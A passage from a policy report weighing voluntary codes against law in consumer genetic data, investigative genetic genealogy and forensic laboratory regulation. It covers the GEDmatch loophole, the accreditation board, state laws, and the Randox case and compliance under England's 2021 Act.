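The voluntary promises gave the court a standard to apply and made it difficult for a bidder to offer anything weaker. But they bound the buyer only because bankruptcy law made the privacy policy relevant, a judge had to approve the sale, and the states had the money and legal powers to demand more, whereas a customer acting alone could only delete their data.

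In May 2025 three US senators introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act, which would require a bankrupt company to get consumers' consent before selling their genetic data. Another Senate bill from that year, the Genomic Data Protection Act, would give consumers nationwide the right to have companies delete their data and destroy their samples. Both bills would set federal rules on matters that the code had left to companies' policies. Texas passed a law in 2025 that restricts the transfer of residents' genome data to companies linked to foreign adversaries.

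### Scoring the code

The code covered a large share of genetic profiles but few companies. Its supporters included Ancestry and 23andMe, which had by far the two largest of the four databases that Science News compared in 2019. The industry had at least 90 companies, but the code had only eight supporters, and GEDmatch was not among those eight.

We don't know how well the companies complied with the code. The Forum removed one of eight supporters after a journalist's report brought the case to light. The low number of known breaches is weak evidence of compliance because nobody is looking for them. To their credit, Ancestry and 23andMe have published reports on police requests, but the code doesn't require anyone to verify the reports.

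The code probably had some effect, but this is unproven. Its text gave legislators a model, which may turn out to be its most useful achievement. But no one has measured whether companies that supported the code shared less data without permission than other companies did, and the code did not prevent the largest known theft of consumers' genetic profiles.

The privacy code did not last well without help from the law. FamilyTreeDNA abandoned it within months because it wanted to help the FBI catch violent criminals. Greenspan may have sincerely believed that this mattered more than the privacy rule, and many of his customers may have agreed. The code still failed them, because he made the exception without first giving them a say. 23andMe's promises lasted through a bankruptcy, but only under court supervision.

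## What do insiders say about self-regulation in investigative genetic genealogy?

FamilyTreeDNA's work for the FBI is a small part of the investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) business. By 2025 police had used IGG to solve more than 1,600 publicised cases worldwide, some involving crimes and others unidentified bodies, according to *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* (Tjader, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Private companies and individuals do much of the work, and only a few American states have passed laws specific to it.

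### From a crime scene to a name

Investigative genetic genealogy starts in an ordinary forensic laboratory, which examines about 20 places in the DNA where a short sequence repeats, because the number of repeats varies from person to person. Police search for the result, called an STR profile, in CODIS, an FBI system that holds the profiles of people convicted of or arrested for serious crimes.

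If nobody in CODIS matches, police can send the sample for a second test, which often reads more than half a million SNPs, single letters of DNA that differ between people. That is enough to recognise distant cousins, but it can also reveal health risks, which an STR profile does not. D’Antoni (2024) writes in *Investigative Genetic Genealogy (IGG)*, a guide for Texas prosecutors, that few American laboratories offer the test and most of those are private.

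The police or a contractor then uploads the SNP profile to GEDmatch or FamilyTreeDNA, both privately owned. The site lists users who share DNA with the unknown person and how much they share, measured in centimorgans. A parent and child share about 3,400 centimorgans out of 6,800. Second cousins share about 210 on average, though the amount varies considerably.

A genealogist uses these matches to build family trees from public records such as obituaries and marriage certificates. Suppose the list contains two second cousins of the unknown person, one on the father's side and one on the mother's. Second cousins share a pair of great-grandparents, so the genealogist traces the descendants of each match's great-grandparents, looking for a man from one family who had children with a woman from the other. Those children are the candidates, and the genealogist narrows them down by sex, age and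 where they lived.

The genealogy work can be quick if a close relative is in the database. D'Antoni describes a Dallas serial rape case in which the FBI had a name the day after it received the SNP results, and a 1983 murder case in which the work took three years. The FBI has its own genealogists, but other agencies hire companies or freelancers, or accept help from volunteers. If the family tree is incomplete, investigators may ask more relatives for DNA.

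Finally, a laboratory compares the STR profile from the crime scene with one from the suspect. Police often collect the suspect's DNA secretly. For the Golden State Killer, whose 2018 arrest made IGG famous, they used a discarded tissue.

The final comparison should catch a mistake in the family tree, but it can't show how someone's DNA got to a crime scene. At a workshop covered in the National Academies' *Forensic Investigative Genetic Genealogy* (2024), the law professor Erin Murphy described a man who spent three and a half years in jail after a genealogical profile led to his wrongful arrest. She said nobody knows how common such errors are because nobody collects the data systematically.

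The private companies have also formed closer ties. In January 2024 Othram, a private laboratory, took over screening and uploading police profiles to FamilyTreeDNA. Later that year GEDmatch's owner announced that Bode, another forensic laboratory company, would manage its commercial dealings over IGG. A company that sells tests to the police may therefore also handle police access to a database.

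### What practitioners said in interviews

In 2024 Christi Guerrini of Baylor College of Medicine and her colleagues published interviews with 24 people involved in investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) in the United States. They described the rapid growth of a "private and largely self-regulating industry". The interviewees stressed that IGG should only generate leads, which police must then confirm by other means.

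Interviewees generally recognised three categories of case, which raise different questions and cause different amounts of controversy. Tjader and colleagues, who drew on expert interviews to design their survey, asked separately about crimes, unidentified remains and abandoned infants found dead, so these are probably the three categories. A match in a criminal case may send someone to prison, while identifying remains usually gives a family an answer. Infant cases can do both, because identifying the baby may lead to the prosecution of its mother.

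Practitioners' beliefs about public opinion also strongly influence their work. This makes sense because GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA are useful to the police only while customers let the police search their profiles. One careless genealogist could frighten customers away and make everybody's cases harder to solve. Practitioners therefore have a shared reputation to protect, as chemical companies did after Bhopal.

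Interviews with 24 people whom researchers selected can't show how often practitioners across the field break the rules. They are better evidence of what practitioners think the public will tolerate than of what it will tolerate. *Genealogists’ perspectives on the use of investigative genetic genealogy* (2022) has similar limits and a smaller sample of eight genealogists, only two of whom had any experience of IGG.

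### What a panel of experts wanted changed

Guerrini's group also ran a policy Delphi, in which experts discuss a subject over several rounds so that researchers can map their disagreements. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* reports that the group invited 44 people and 34 accepted. At a virtual meeting in April 2023, 27 of them discussed what policymakers should look at, and the researchers turned the discussion into a list of 33 practices. That summer, 31 people completed a survey on how urgent each practice was.

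Nine practices passed all four of the researchers' thresholds for top priority. Survey respondents also said whether they favoured or opposed certain practices and policies. The table combines the "strongly" and "somewhat" answers.

| Practice or policy | In favour | Neutral | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches that breach a database's terms | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| Laboratories reusing IGG samples for research | 1 | 5 | 25 |
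| Secretly testing relatives who are not suspects | 8 | 1 | 22 |
| IGG only with a court's permission and oversight | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| Compulsory licences for genealogists | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| Regulation by federal law | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Regulation by state laws | 19 | 5 | 7 |
| Regulation by practitioners' and stakeholders' guidelines | 21 | 4 | 6 |

Agreement was strongest on police searches that breach a database's terms, which 15 of the 31 chose as one of their three highest priorities, more than twice as many as chose anything else. However, concern about private laboratories was more widespread. Their possible reuse of DNA samples and data got the highest overall priority score, 107 out of 124. Poor management of samples and data (106) and weak oversight of the quality of laboratories' work (104) also scored higher than searches against terms (99). Nobody has reported a laboratory selling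 IGG samples or data, so the worry about reuse is about what laboratories could do.

Most panel members favoured federal law, state laws and practitioners' guidelines, so the panel did not treat law and self-regulation as alternatives. "Self-regulation of IGG" was one of the 33 practices but was not among the top nine, which included the patchwork of different rules.

The panel's membership probably influenced some of these answers. Thirteen of the 34 recruits gave genetic genealogy as an area of expertise and ten gave law enforcement, so it's not surprising that most opposed having to ask a court. Their support for compulsory licences is more telling, because some of them would have to get one. Only three recruits had expertise in running databases. This may help explain why the databases' freedom to change their terms at any time was not a top priority, though the panel may have worried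 more about other things.

### What the public wants

Surveys have found that most Americans support IGG for serious crimes. *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases?* (Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) drew on 1,587 responses collected soon after the Golden State Killer's arrest and suggested that reports of privacy concerns might be exaggerated. In a later national sample, which Guerrini presented at the National Academies workshop, more than 90% supported using IGG to identify violent criminals, but only about half supported it for non-violent crimes.

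The public seems content for private genealogists to work on IGG cases as long as somebody supervises them. Tjader and colleagues surveyed 1,123 American adults, of whom 78% said that IGG should be regulated, 4% said it should not and 18% were unsure. Among those who did not oppose regulation, 54% named the federal government as a possible regulator, 40% state governments and 14% police leadership. Two thirds of the main sample wanted professional or independent genealogists to build the family trees, and only a quarter wanted the police to do it.

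The survey also included a choice experiment, which forces people to make trade-offs. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary IGG programmes and, for each pair, chose the one they thought was better for society, or no IGG at all. The programmes differed in six features, including how many extra cases they would solve and how police would get DNA from a suspect's relatives. The researchers estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

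People objected much more to secret collection of relatives' DNA, which scored −0.46, than to compulsory collection by warrant, which scored 0.20, nearly as high as voluntary collection at 0.26. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 0.72, or 33% of the combined gaps for all six features (about 2.17). The number of extra cases solved accounted for 31% of that total and the type of crime for 12%.

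The privacy of the databases' own customers accounted for only 1%, but every option gave police at least the customers' names, so nobody could choose a programme that kept customers anonymous. When the survey asked directly, 79% still said that policies should protect customers' privacy. Only 34% had heard of IGG before they took part, so many of these opinions were probably new and could change.

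The experts and the public answered different questions about relatives' privacy. The experts gave their lowest priority score to databases not needing consent from customers' relatives, and thought it impossible to get consent from every cousin before a search. The public put relatives' privacy first and objected to police secretly collecting a relative's DNA, which most of the experts also opposed.

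### The terms of GEDmatch

Few states have laws on IGG, so the two databases' terms of service are often the main rules on whose DNA the police can search. Law professor Natalie Ram calls these platforms "the most powerful regulators we have for most Americans" in The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023).

In 2019 GEDmatch's co-founder, Curtis Rogers, let police search the site for an assault suspect in Utah. The site's terms did not allow this, and he did not tell its users. He defended the decision to BuzzFeed News, saying the case was "as close to a homicide as you can get". That May, the site opted everyone out of police searches by default. Within a month, Florida police had a warrant for information on relatives whom the new default had hidden.

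In July 2020 a hack briefly opted all 1.45 million GEDmatch profiles in to police searches, although users had opted in only about 280,000 of them. In January 2021 GEDmatch itself opted everyone in to searches to identify human remains. By then its founders had sold the site to Verogen, a biotechnology company that Qiagen later bought.

Most of the deliberate changes had reasonable arguments behind them. For example, many people who would refuse to help convict a cousin might be glad to help identify a cousin's remains. But the owners decided each time, and users could only adjust their settings or leave. The site doesn't routinely publish how many people have opted in. Leah Larkin, a genealogist and privacy advocate, estimated in 2023 that about 700,000 had.

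### A board that hopes to make state rules unnecessary

In 2022 six people in the field announced a non-profit, the Investigative Genetic Genealogy Accreditation Board (IGGAB). They explained why in *Investigative Genetic Genealogy is in Urgent Need of Standards* (Gurney, Moore and colleagues). Police had no good way to tell whether a genealogist was competent, and the founders knew of several cases in which inexperienced people had wasted police time and money or, at worst, damaged the case beyond repair. A genealogist who ignored the databases' terms could move on to another client.

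The founders wanted IGG to be "a self-regulating field", and they were unusually open about pursuing this in response to the threat of legislation. They hoped that if the board's standards were good enough, states would not feel the need to write their own and would leave certification to the board. They also warned that legislators might ban IGG if the public came to believe that practitioners routinely broke the databases' terms.

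The board published professional standards and a code of ethics in December 2023 and launched its exam in April 2025. By early 2026 it had accredited 34 people, according to the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) Sub-Panel Virtual Meeting* (2026). No one keeps a count of practitioners, so the proportion accredited is unknown.

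IGGAB's founders promised graded punishments, and under its exam terms, breaking its code may lead to suspension or permanent loss of accreditation. The board also has a public register, so a client could check whether someone was still listed. It told Maryland officials in February 2026 that it had set up an ethics committee, but the update, as they summarised it, mentions no disciplinary case. The board has 34 members and has been accrediting people for less than a year, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how strict it will be.

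Losing accreditation might not hurt a genealogist much, since agencies remain free to hire people who never had it. In *Hiring qualified Forensic Investigative Genetic Genealogy (FIGG) practitioners*, McLean, Fahey and colleagues (2026) advise public agencies to "consider" candidates' credentials. They wrote for a national collaborative of crime laboratories, companies and researchers, which published voluntary guidelines on IGG in 2023 and has since updated them (Luther, 2026, *Setting the Standard*). If agencies refused to hire anyone without accreditation, they could do for IGG what the big manufacturers did for chemical distributors.

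Organisations can now seek accreditation as well. On 31 August 2026 A2LA, a non-profit that accredits laboratories, launched what it called the first accreditation programme for organisations that do IGG. The programme applies ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, which emphasises professional judgement, documentation and monitoring of competence. It adds an outside check that the field had lacked, but it is also voluntary.

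### What practitioners did when the rules got in the way

When GEDmatch opted everyone out of police searches in May 2019, practitioners lost most of the matches they relied on. Some got around this by changing the search fields in one of the site's comparison tools, which made it display profiles whose owners had not agreed to police searches.

The Intercept reported in August 2023 that several well-known genealogists had used this loophole, including CeCe Moore and Margaret Press, two of the accreditation board's six founding authors. Moore did not respond to requests for comment. Press co-founded the DNA Doe Project, a volunteer group that identifies bodies. After the article appeared, she acknowledged that the group's leaders and volunteers had seen opted-out profiles between May 2019 and January 2021. She had discouraged her team from reporting the fault to GEDmatch, and said she now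 knew she was wrong.

The practice came to light in July 2023, during a mock cross-examination held as a training exercise at a conference. A DNA expert playing the opposing lawyer asked the genealogist Cairenn Binder, who had worked for the DNA Doe Project, whether she had used the loophole, and how often. "A handful," she answered. "Maybe up to a dozen." Binder later called the loophole a security flaw in *The emotional impact of working in Investigative Genetic Genealogy* (2024) and wrote that "many (if not most)" practitioners had known about it.

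If she is right, peer pressure failed in the sort of small profession where it should work best. Its members knew one another, and many knew about the breach, but for about four years nobody made it public. They had strong reasons to keep quiet, because the extra matches helped them identify the dead and a scandal would have hurt the whole field.

Binder has since passed the board's exam and joined its advisory board, according to Ramapo College, where she works. The board could hardly have punished her for using the loophole, because she did so before its code existed. Unlike others, she had also answered a direct question honestly and in public, and she received months of abuse for it. But the board has not yet had to show that it would act against one of its own leading members.

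The loophole is not the only example. The Intercept describes several others:

- The FBI and a California cold case team identified a murder victim through MyHeritage, which forbids police searches without a court order.
- A genealogist working on the Golden State Killer case had also uploaded his DNA to MyHeritage without telling the company. She said that an FBI lawyer had approved, on the view that police may go wherever the public can.
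- A US marshal used IGG to solve a decades-old prison escape, a crime that neither the databases' terms nor federal policy covers.
- Genealogists working with police have given AncestryDNA kits to suspects' possible relatives, although Ancestry bars the use of its service to investigate crimes unless a court orders it.

The last practice extends beyond rogue genealogists. D'Antoni's guide tells prosecutors to test relatives with consumer kits such as AncestryDNA. He reasons that the relatives keep control of their data and police see the results only with permission, but this appears to ignore Ancestry's own wishes.

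Nobody can say how common these breaches are, because one that never reaches a courtroom or a journalist will probably stay secret. When *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One* (2022) reviewed the field, no rule required anyone to report the use of IGG, and most states still have no such rule. Prosecutors also often argue that a genealogical lead is like a tip from an informant, so they don't have to tell the defence how they got it.

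### Federal policy and state laws

The US Justice Department issued an interim policy on IGG in 2019, and it was still interim in 2026. Maryland, Utah and Montana have passed laws on IGG since 2019. Florida has one too, but it mainly provides grants and requires reports on how agencies use them. The table compares the Justice Department policy with the Maryland, Utah and Montana laws.

| | Justice Department (2019) | Maryland (2021) | Montana (2021) | Utah (2023) |
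|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases | Murder, attempted murder, sexual assault and unidentified remains, with exceptions for threats to the public | Murder, rape, serious sexual offences and continuing threats to the public | No limit | Mostly violent crimes |
| Approval before a search | A prosecutor | A court | A court, by warrant | No court approval |
| DNA from relatives who are not suspects | Informed consent, unless asking would compromise the investigation | Written consent, recorded on video or audio; secret collection needs a court order | No rule | Secret collection only if asking would compromise the investigation |
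| Who enforces it | The Department, mainly through its funding | Courts, prosecutors and people who sue | The court that considers the warrant | Yearly public reports and a review, but no private lawsuits |

The federal policy also requires police to try CODIS and other reasonable methods first, and to use only databases that tell their users about police searches. Police can't arrest anyone on an IGG lead alone. But the policy binds only federal agencies and those that use federal money for IGG, so a police department that pays for its own tests can ignore it.

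Maryland's law turns many of the same rules into legal duties. A police officer must swear to a court that the case qualifies, and the database must have its users' express consent. After a case ends, the court must order the samples and genealogical data destroyed. Wilfully keeping them is a crime, and anyone whose genetic information is wrongly collected, kept or disclosed can sue for at least $5,000 per violation. Defendants can also ask a judge to allow IGG to help prove their innocence. The National Academies summary says a court can allow police to collect a relative's DNA secretly after the relative has refused, but Tjader and colleagues say the law bans this.

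Maryland has carried out only some of its legal duties on IGG. It published its yearly reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and a panel of interested parties reviews them. But the law also required the state to license the laboratories and genealogists that do the work, and the state missed the deadline. In March 2026, officials were still trying to estimate the cost of a licensing board so they could request funding. They had also considered asking the legislature to drop the requirement.

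Maryland was delayed partly because it had no other state's licensing system to copy. By then IGGAB, a private body, had written standards, set an exam and accredited 34 people, so it was quicker than the state on this point. IGGAB had offered to help, and state officials were considering whether to invite it to a meeting. A licence based on IGGAB's exam would be a form of co-regulation and would give genealogists much more reason to fear losing accreditation.

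### Practitioners' objections to the laws

Many practitioners think legislators don't understand what they are regulating. Binder writes that her director, David Gurney, compares dealing with their bills to a game of "Whack-a-Mole". She also points out that a new law or a change at a database could end her profession overnight. Practitioners have an obvious interest in avoiding that, but some of their objections are good.

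The best point insiders make is that a warrant, though it sounds like a privacy protection, may let police search everyone in a database, including people who opted out. The Florida warrant was meant to reach those people. Warrants could also give police access to larger databases whose operators now refuse all police searches. Montana's law protects people from a search without a judge's approval, but it may do little for someone who doesn't want to take part at all.

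Practitioners who work across state lines also face conflicting rules, some with severe penalties. This complaint is reasonable, but it supports having one national law at least as much as it supports self-regulation.

The case against licences is weaker. One member of the Delphi panel called them unnecessary because police don't make arrests on the strength of IGG alone. The confirming test that police run before an arrest reduces the danger from a bad family tree, but it doesn't protect the hundreds of innocent people whose details a genealogist may collect along the way, and it can't undo a search of profiles that were off limits. Others complained that Maryland's licensing rules would slow IGG down. Murphy, who described many of the existing rules as "the fox guarding the hen house", replied that new technology should wait until the safeguards are ready.

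### Scoring the field

Self-regulation covers databases well, but its coverage of everyone else is poor or unknown. Both consumer databases that allow police access have rules for it. The board has accredited 34 genealogists out of an unknown number, and the rest don't have to join. Some private laboratories are accredited, but accreditation is not generally required.

Compliance seems to have been poor, at least before 2023. Some of the field's most prominent members used the loophole, and police have searched at least one database that forbids police searches. These cases are not enough to estimate how often the rules are broken, and behaviour may have improved since the board published its code, but neither the board nor the databases have published evidence of an improvement.

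Self-regulation probably has little effect on the people most at risk. Police use IGG to find someone who is usually not in the database, through relatives who are. A person who never took a DNA test can't opt out when a cousin takes one. In 2018 researchers predicted that a database of about 3 million people could be used to identify nearly every American of European descent. GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA together hold about 4 million profiles, though police can search only some of them.

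Ray Wickenheiser, who runs New York State Police's crime laboratories, argues that people have a right to use their own DNA to help solve a crime. Murphy answers that uploading it can't count as consent for a brother or cousin. Family historians can also expose relatives' secrets, such as an adoption or affair, and few people would require them to get every relative's permission first, but unlike police they can't arrest anyone. Maryland's law has rules on secret testing, data destruction and the types of crime, which can protect relatives even if nobody asks for their consent. The databases' opt-out settings protect only people who use the databases.

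The field's greatest weakness is that its rules don't hold reliably. Rogers made an exception to GEDmatch's terms for one violent assault, and some genealogists bypassed the site's new default setting as soon as it hid matches they needed. Most of these people were trying to catch a dangerous man or identify a dead woman. The rules failed in sympathetic cases, which are common in IGG because its own rules reserve it for the worst crimes and unidentified remains.

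## What happened when forensic laboratories ran on voluntary standards?

Investigative genetic genealogists are still working out their rules. Ordinary forensic laboratories in England and Wales have had a written code since 2011, but for more than a decade the Forensic Science Regulator had no power to enforce it. Parliament has since given the code legal force. The Regulator wrote in 2023 that the statutory version kept the same underlying model, so we can see roughly what the law added.

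### A market without an enforcer

Police in England and Wales used to send much of their laboratory work to the state-owned Forensic Science Service. The government closed it in 2012, saying the service was losing about £2 million a month, according to Parallel Parliament's *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System (S&T Committee Report) Debate* (2021). Private companies took over the work, and the 43 police forces mostly bought from them separately.

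The forces then cut their spending on outside laboratories. Some companies went into administration, and others had to suspend work. Police also did more of the work themselves. According to a later UK Parliament report, a Commons committee had warned in 2011 that police were turning from the laboratories' customers into their competitors.

The Forensic Science Regulator, a public official, wrote the standards for this market. Under the Regulator's code, laboratories were supposed to validate their methods, by testing whether they gave the right answer, and show that their staff were competent. Most were supposed to prove this by getting accreditation from UKAS. But the Regulator could not order a laboratory to do anything. UK Parliament's *UK Forensic science is in a state of crisis* pointed out that the government had promised statutory powers since 2012 and still had not provided them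 in May 2019. The main exception to this voluntary system was DNA and fingerprint work, for which the 2018 Regulations required accreditation.

That month the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee finished an inquiry that had heard 50 witnesses and received 103 written submissions. Its report, *Forensic science and the criminal justice system*, called the quality and delivery of forensic science "inadequate". It quoted a warning from Gillian Tully, the Regulator at the time, that the field was "lurching from crisis to crisis". The committee blamed a lack of money and leadership. The government's nine-page reply mentioned more than a dozen bodies with some role in forensic science, and one peer suggested in the 2021 debate that having so many was part of the problem.

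Compliance was worst outside the traditional laboratory. According to The Justice Gap's *Forensic science quality on a ‘knife-edge’*, one of the Regulator's annual reports from before the new law found that fewer than a third of crime scene investigators met the standard for even straightforward work. Investigators who fell short could still do sound work, but a court had no easy way to know which ones did.

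Gary Pugh, who became Regulator in 2021, later gave some of the reasons to the same Lords committee. When he asked whom he regulated, nobody could tell him, because there was no register. Some organisations saw accreditation as a badge. They either did the minimum and failed, or built a management system far too complicated for their needs. Others had started work on the standards but felt no pressure to finish.

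Fees were probably not the main obstacle to accreditation. UKAS's chief executive said in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025) that accreditation costs the smallest provider about £6,000 a year, and that a more typical bill is £20,000. Preparing for accreditation takes much more effort. Pugh found that 59 organisations were each validating their own methods for digital evidence, such as data from phones, when they could have shared much of the work. A laboratory that paid for the preparation and accreditation before the law required it also had to compete for police contracts with laboratories that had not.

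### Randox Testing Services

Randox Testing Services analysed blood and other samples for drugs. In January 2017 the company found irregularities in its data during an internal investigation, and told Greater Manchester Police and the regulatory authorities. The National Police Chiefs’ Council's *National operation to retest manipulated forensic samples continues* (2018) reported that the suspected manipulation might have affected more than 10,500 cases in 42 police force areas.

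By December 2018 the authorities had fully revisited about 2,700 of these cases, and the outcome had changed in at least 90, all of them driving cases. Prosecutors dropped 50 of them, and magistrates' courts overturned convictions in the other 40. Separately, the Court of Appeal overturned one more conviction and reduced a sentence. Retesting took longer than planned because few independent laboratories could do it.

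About 3% of the revisited cases therefore had a new outcome, but this doesn't measure how many results were wrong, because a false reading doesn't change the verdict if the true one is also over the legal limit. Police also dropped around 2,300 cases from the retesting programme because a new result was unlikely to affect what happened in court.

Suspicion also fell on Trimega Laboratories, where some of the same people had worked. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice said in *Toxicology tests in court proceedings* that it was treating all of Trimega's results from 2010 to 2014, and most of Randox's drug tests from 2013 to 2017, as potentially unreliable. If the allegations are true, the manipulation lasted for years and moved from one company to another.

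Randox was accredited while this was going on. Accreditation probably failed to catch it because assessors depend on a laboratory's records, though the police chiefs and the Regulator did not explain the failure in their notices. UKAS assesses each laboratory every year, with a full reassessment in the fourth. Its assessors can notice a missing quality check, but they are much less likely to notice that someone has altered a failed check to look like a pass, because the file then looks the same as a genuine one.

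Nobody was punished. The Regulator had no power to investigate Randox and could only check the integrity of data at other toxicology laboratories and wait for the police. In November 2024, after seven years, Greater Manchester Police dropped the case against seven suspects. The force cited an "unprecedented mass of materials" and a lack of money to analyse them, according to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 07-2024* (2024). The Regulator was still trying to get access to the evidence to learn from it.

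Randox's *Response to Greater Manchester Police Decision* stresses that the company's own whistleblowing revealed the problem. The point is fair but worrying, because an outside check might never have found the problem if the company had kept quiet.

### What the 2021 Act added

The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the Regulator powers to investigate from July 2022. The statutory code and the power to enforce it followed in October 2023. The code defines 51 kinds of forensic activity and required compliance for 34 of them from the start.

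The law works in three main ways:

- Anyone who reports on these activities for a court must declare whether they have complied with the code. If they have not, they must explain what they did to reduce the risk of error. The defence can use a failure to comply to argue that the evidence is inadmissible.
- The Regulator can demand information from a provider, and can issue a compliance notice, which is an order to put a problem right.
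- Each organisation must name a senior person who is accountable for its compliance.

To issue a compliance notice, the Regulator must believe that a provider's work creates a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial. A breach of the code alone is not enough. Pugh defended this threshold because it makes the Regulator focus on danger rather than paperwork. It also lets a provider stay out of compliance for years as long as the risk seems manageable.

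The clearest sign that the new powers changed behaviour comes from CCTV. Police chiefs had written their own framework of training and standards for officers who collect footage, but when Pugh surveyed the forces, he found that many did not understand it and compliance was very low. He pointed out that the framework now counted as part of the code, so he could enforce it. By his second annual report, more than 70,000 officers had met its requirements, and by December 2025, 120,000 had. Nobody has shown that cases improved as a result.

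The law also made problems easier to see. Some digital units that answered Pugh's first survey volunteered that colleagues elsewhere in the same force were ignoring the standards. He then wrote to the senior accountable person in each force and asked about every unit. Measured compliance fell because the survey now included units it had missed. One unit agreed to send its figures only if he did not tell another unit in the same force.

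### Compliance since 2023

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 25 July 2024* (2026) estimates what share of cases in each activity complied with the code. The table gives some of these estimates.

| Activity | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human DNA analysis | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Blood tests for drug-driving limits | 90% or more | 90% or more |
| Fingerprint comparison | 75–89% | 90% or more |
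| Footwear mark comparison | 75–89% | 90% or more |
| Handwriting | 90% or more | 63% |
| Crime scene examination | 43% | 40% |
| Data from phones, computers and other storage devices | 19% | 33% |
| Specialist video work | 2% | 19% |

These figures are rough. The organisations supplied the data themselves, and only 80 of the 136 on the new survey system responded. The 2023 survey counted a failure in one part of an activity against the whole activity, while the 2025 survey looked at each part separately. This change may explain much of the apparent improvement in digital work. Figures can also vary widely for activities that few organisations carry out, such as handwriting, which only three reported doing.

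Voluntary standards had worked better than their critics suggest. In the 2023 survey, which the Regulator sent out a few months before the code took effect, 22 of the 34 activities already had compliance of 75% or more. Providers knew by then that the law was coming, so some of this compliance may have been a response to it. But the fields with the highest compliance also had a long history of accreditation, including some, such as footwear marks, that the 2018 Regulations had never covered. Voluntary accreditation seems to have worked reasonably well in established laboratories used to formal quality control, but it worked badly at crime scenes and in digital units, where many people worked outside a laboratory.

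The statute has not yet closed that gap. In October 2023 the Regulator learned that organisations had done badly in tests of estimating a vehicle's speed from video, evidence that can decide whether a driver goes to prison. The inquiry grew to cover 48 organisations, and in August 2024 none of those doing the work had the required accreditation. Fifteen police organisations stopped the work as soon as the Regulator wrote to them about the risks, and he told them to review their old cases. He did not issue a compliance notice to any of the others.

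The rules for crime scenes were part of the problem. Pugh admitted that the first code had treated a scene like a laboratory. Assessors inspected all 149 sites from which crime scene investigators worked, even where a force used the same procedures at each one. The Forensic Science Regulator removed the accreditation requirement in October 2025, planned to restore it in a simpler form in April 2027, and announced further changes in the *Regulator’s Notification* (2026). The statute let him impose an unsuitable rule on everyone, but it also required him to consult the people he regulated before he rewrote the code.

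By July 2025 the Regulator had issued no compliance notices and had made five formal demands for information, to four parties. One reason may be that, as Pugh said, most organisations cooperated without orders. Another may be that the office is small. The Lords committee heard that it had recently had the equivalent of 8.4 full-time staff and less than £800,000 a year. Pugh's successor, Marc Bailey, has a team of 14 but wants formal powers of inspection, and penalties that rise with the size of the organisation so that large ones can't ignore them.

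### What accreditation catches and what it misses

The largest failure Pugh dealt with as Regulator happened at a company that tested drivers' blood for drugs and appeared to be fully accredited and compliant with the code. Problems with its results led to the withdrawal of 1,700 prosecutions. Pugh described the company as a reputable business that had not understood how closely the courts would examine its work. He did not accuse it of fraud, so an accredited laboratory can fail badly even when nobody is trying to deceive the assessors.

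A smaller error at another company, Key Forensic Services, shows how this can happen. A laboratory sets its instruments using samples of known strength, then checks the settings with other known samples, which should come from a different batch. If both sets come from the same batch and it is too strong, the instrument will give wrong readings and the check will not detect the error.

Between June and September 2024, Key Forensic Services used the same batch for both. It reported the mistake, and an independent review concluded that no results were invalid. The code had not directly required separate batches, though UKAS had asked for them where possible in its guidance. The next version of the code explicitly required them.

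Drug-driving tests were in the top band for compliance in both surveys, yet Randox, Key Forensic Services and the company with the 1,700 prosecutions all did this kind of work, so high compliance doesn't guarantee reliable results. Toxicology isn't necessarily worse than other fields, because its errors may just be easier to detect. Another laboratory can check the number a blood test produces, and the law sets a limit to compare it with. Perhaps nobody will notice if a digital unit overlooks a message on a phone.

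Accreditation is best at finding weaknesses that show up in a laboratory's records, such as an untested method, a missing procedure or an analyst with no proof of competence. These are the usual sources of honest error. Accreditation is much worse at catching plausible mistakes that the standard doesn't mention, or people who falsify the records that assessors read.

Insiders have found many of the problems that accreditation missed. All three toxicology companies reported themselves. In the year to July 2025 the Regulator received 183 reports of possible quality failures, and 77% came from the organisations responsible. The code requires these reports, but Pugh thinks forensic science also has a strong culture of owning up, which he compares to that of airline pilots. Bailey has also begun to receive reports of near misses.

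The statute depends on this part of self-regulation, but a laboratory with dishonest managers won't report itself, and an employee who tries to report it may fear for their job. An anonymous hotline for such cases received four reports that year. The Regulator's office also struggles to keep up. By the end of the period, it had closed only 34 of the year's 183 reports, and 40 from before July 2022 were still open.

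### American laboratories and the Texas licence

The United States has no national equivalent of the 2021 Act. Laboratories that put profiles into the CODIS database must be accredited and follow FBI standards, but many of the private companies that do genealogical testing are not bound by these requirements. Rules for most other forensic work vary by state, and many states do not require accreditation.

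*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report by a committee of the National Academies, recommended compulsory accreditation for laboratories and compulsory certification for the people who work in them. It also recommended making public laboratories independent of police and prosecutors and creating a federal agency to oversee the field. Congress never set up the agency or made accreditation compulsory nationwide. Most public crime laboratories became accredited anyway, which resembles the pattern in established British laboratories.

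Texas went further than most states. Since 2005 state law has generally barred courts from admitting forensic analysis from unaccredited laboratories, although it exempts some fields, including fingerprints. This is stricter than the English rule, which lets a laboratory declare that it has not complied and leaves the court to decide. The same Texas law created the Texas Forensic Science Commission, which investigates complaints of negligence and misconduct. Since 2019 most analysts in the fields that require accreditation have also needed a licence from the Commission.

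Accreditation belongs to the laboratory, so an analyst who leaves after a scandal can start again at another accredited laboratory. The suspicions about Trimega and Randox involve people who worked at both. If they had needed personal licences, a regulator could have stopped them from moving, but licences don't help to detect fraud, so it could have acted only after finding out what had happened at the first company.

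The Colorado Bureau of Investigation had a similar failure in an accredited state laboratory. In 2023 it discovered that one of its most experienced DNA analysts had been deleting or leaving out data, and it later identified problems in about 1,000 of her cases. It did not find that she had invented DNA matches. Prosecutors charged her with 102 felonies in January 2025. Colleagues had questioned her work years earlier, but she had gone back to casework after a review. Neither accreditation assessments nor her managers, who had more information than any assessor, had stopped her.

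### Police as customers

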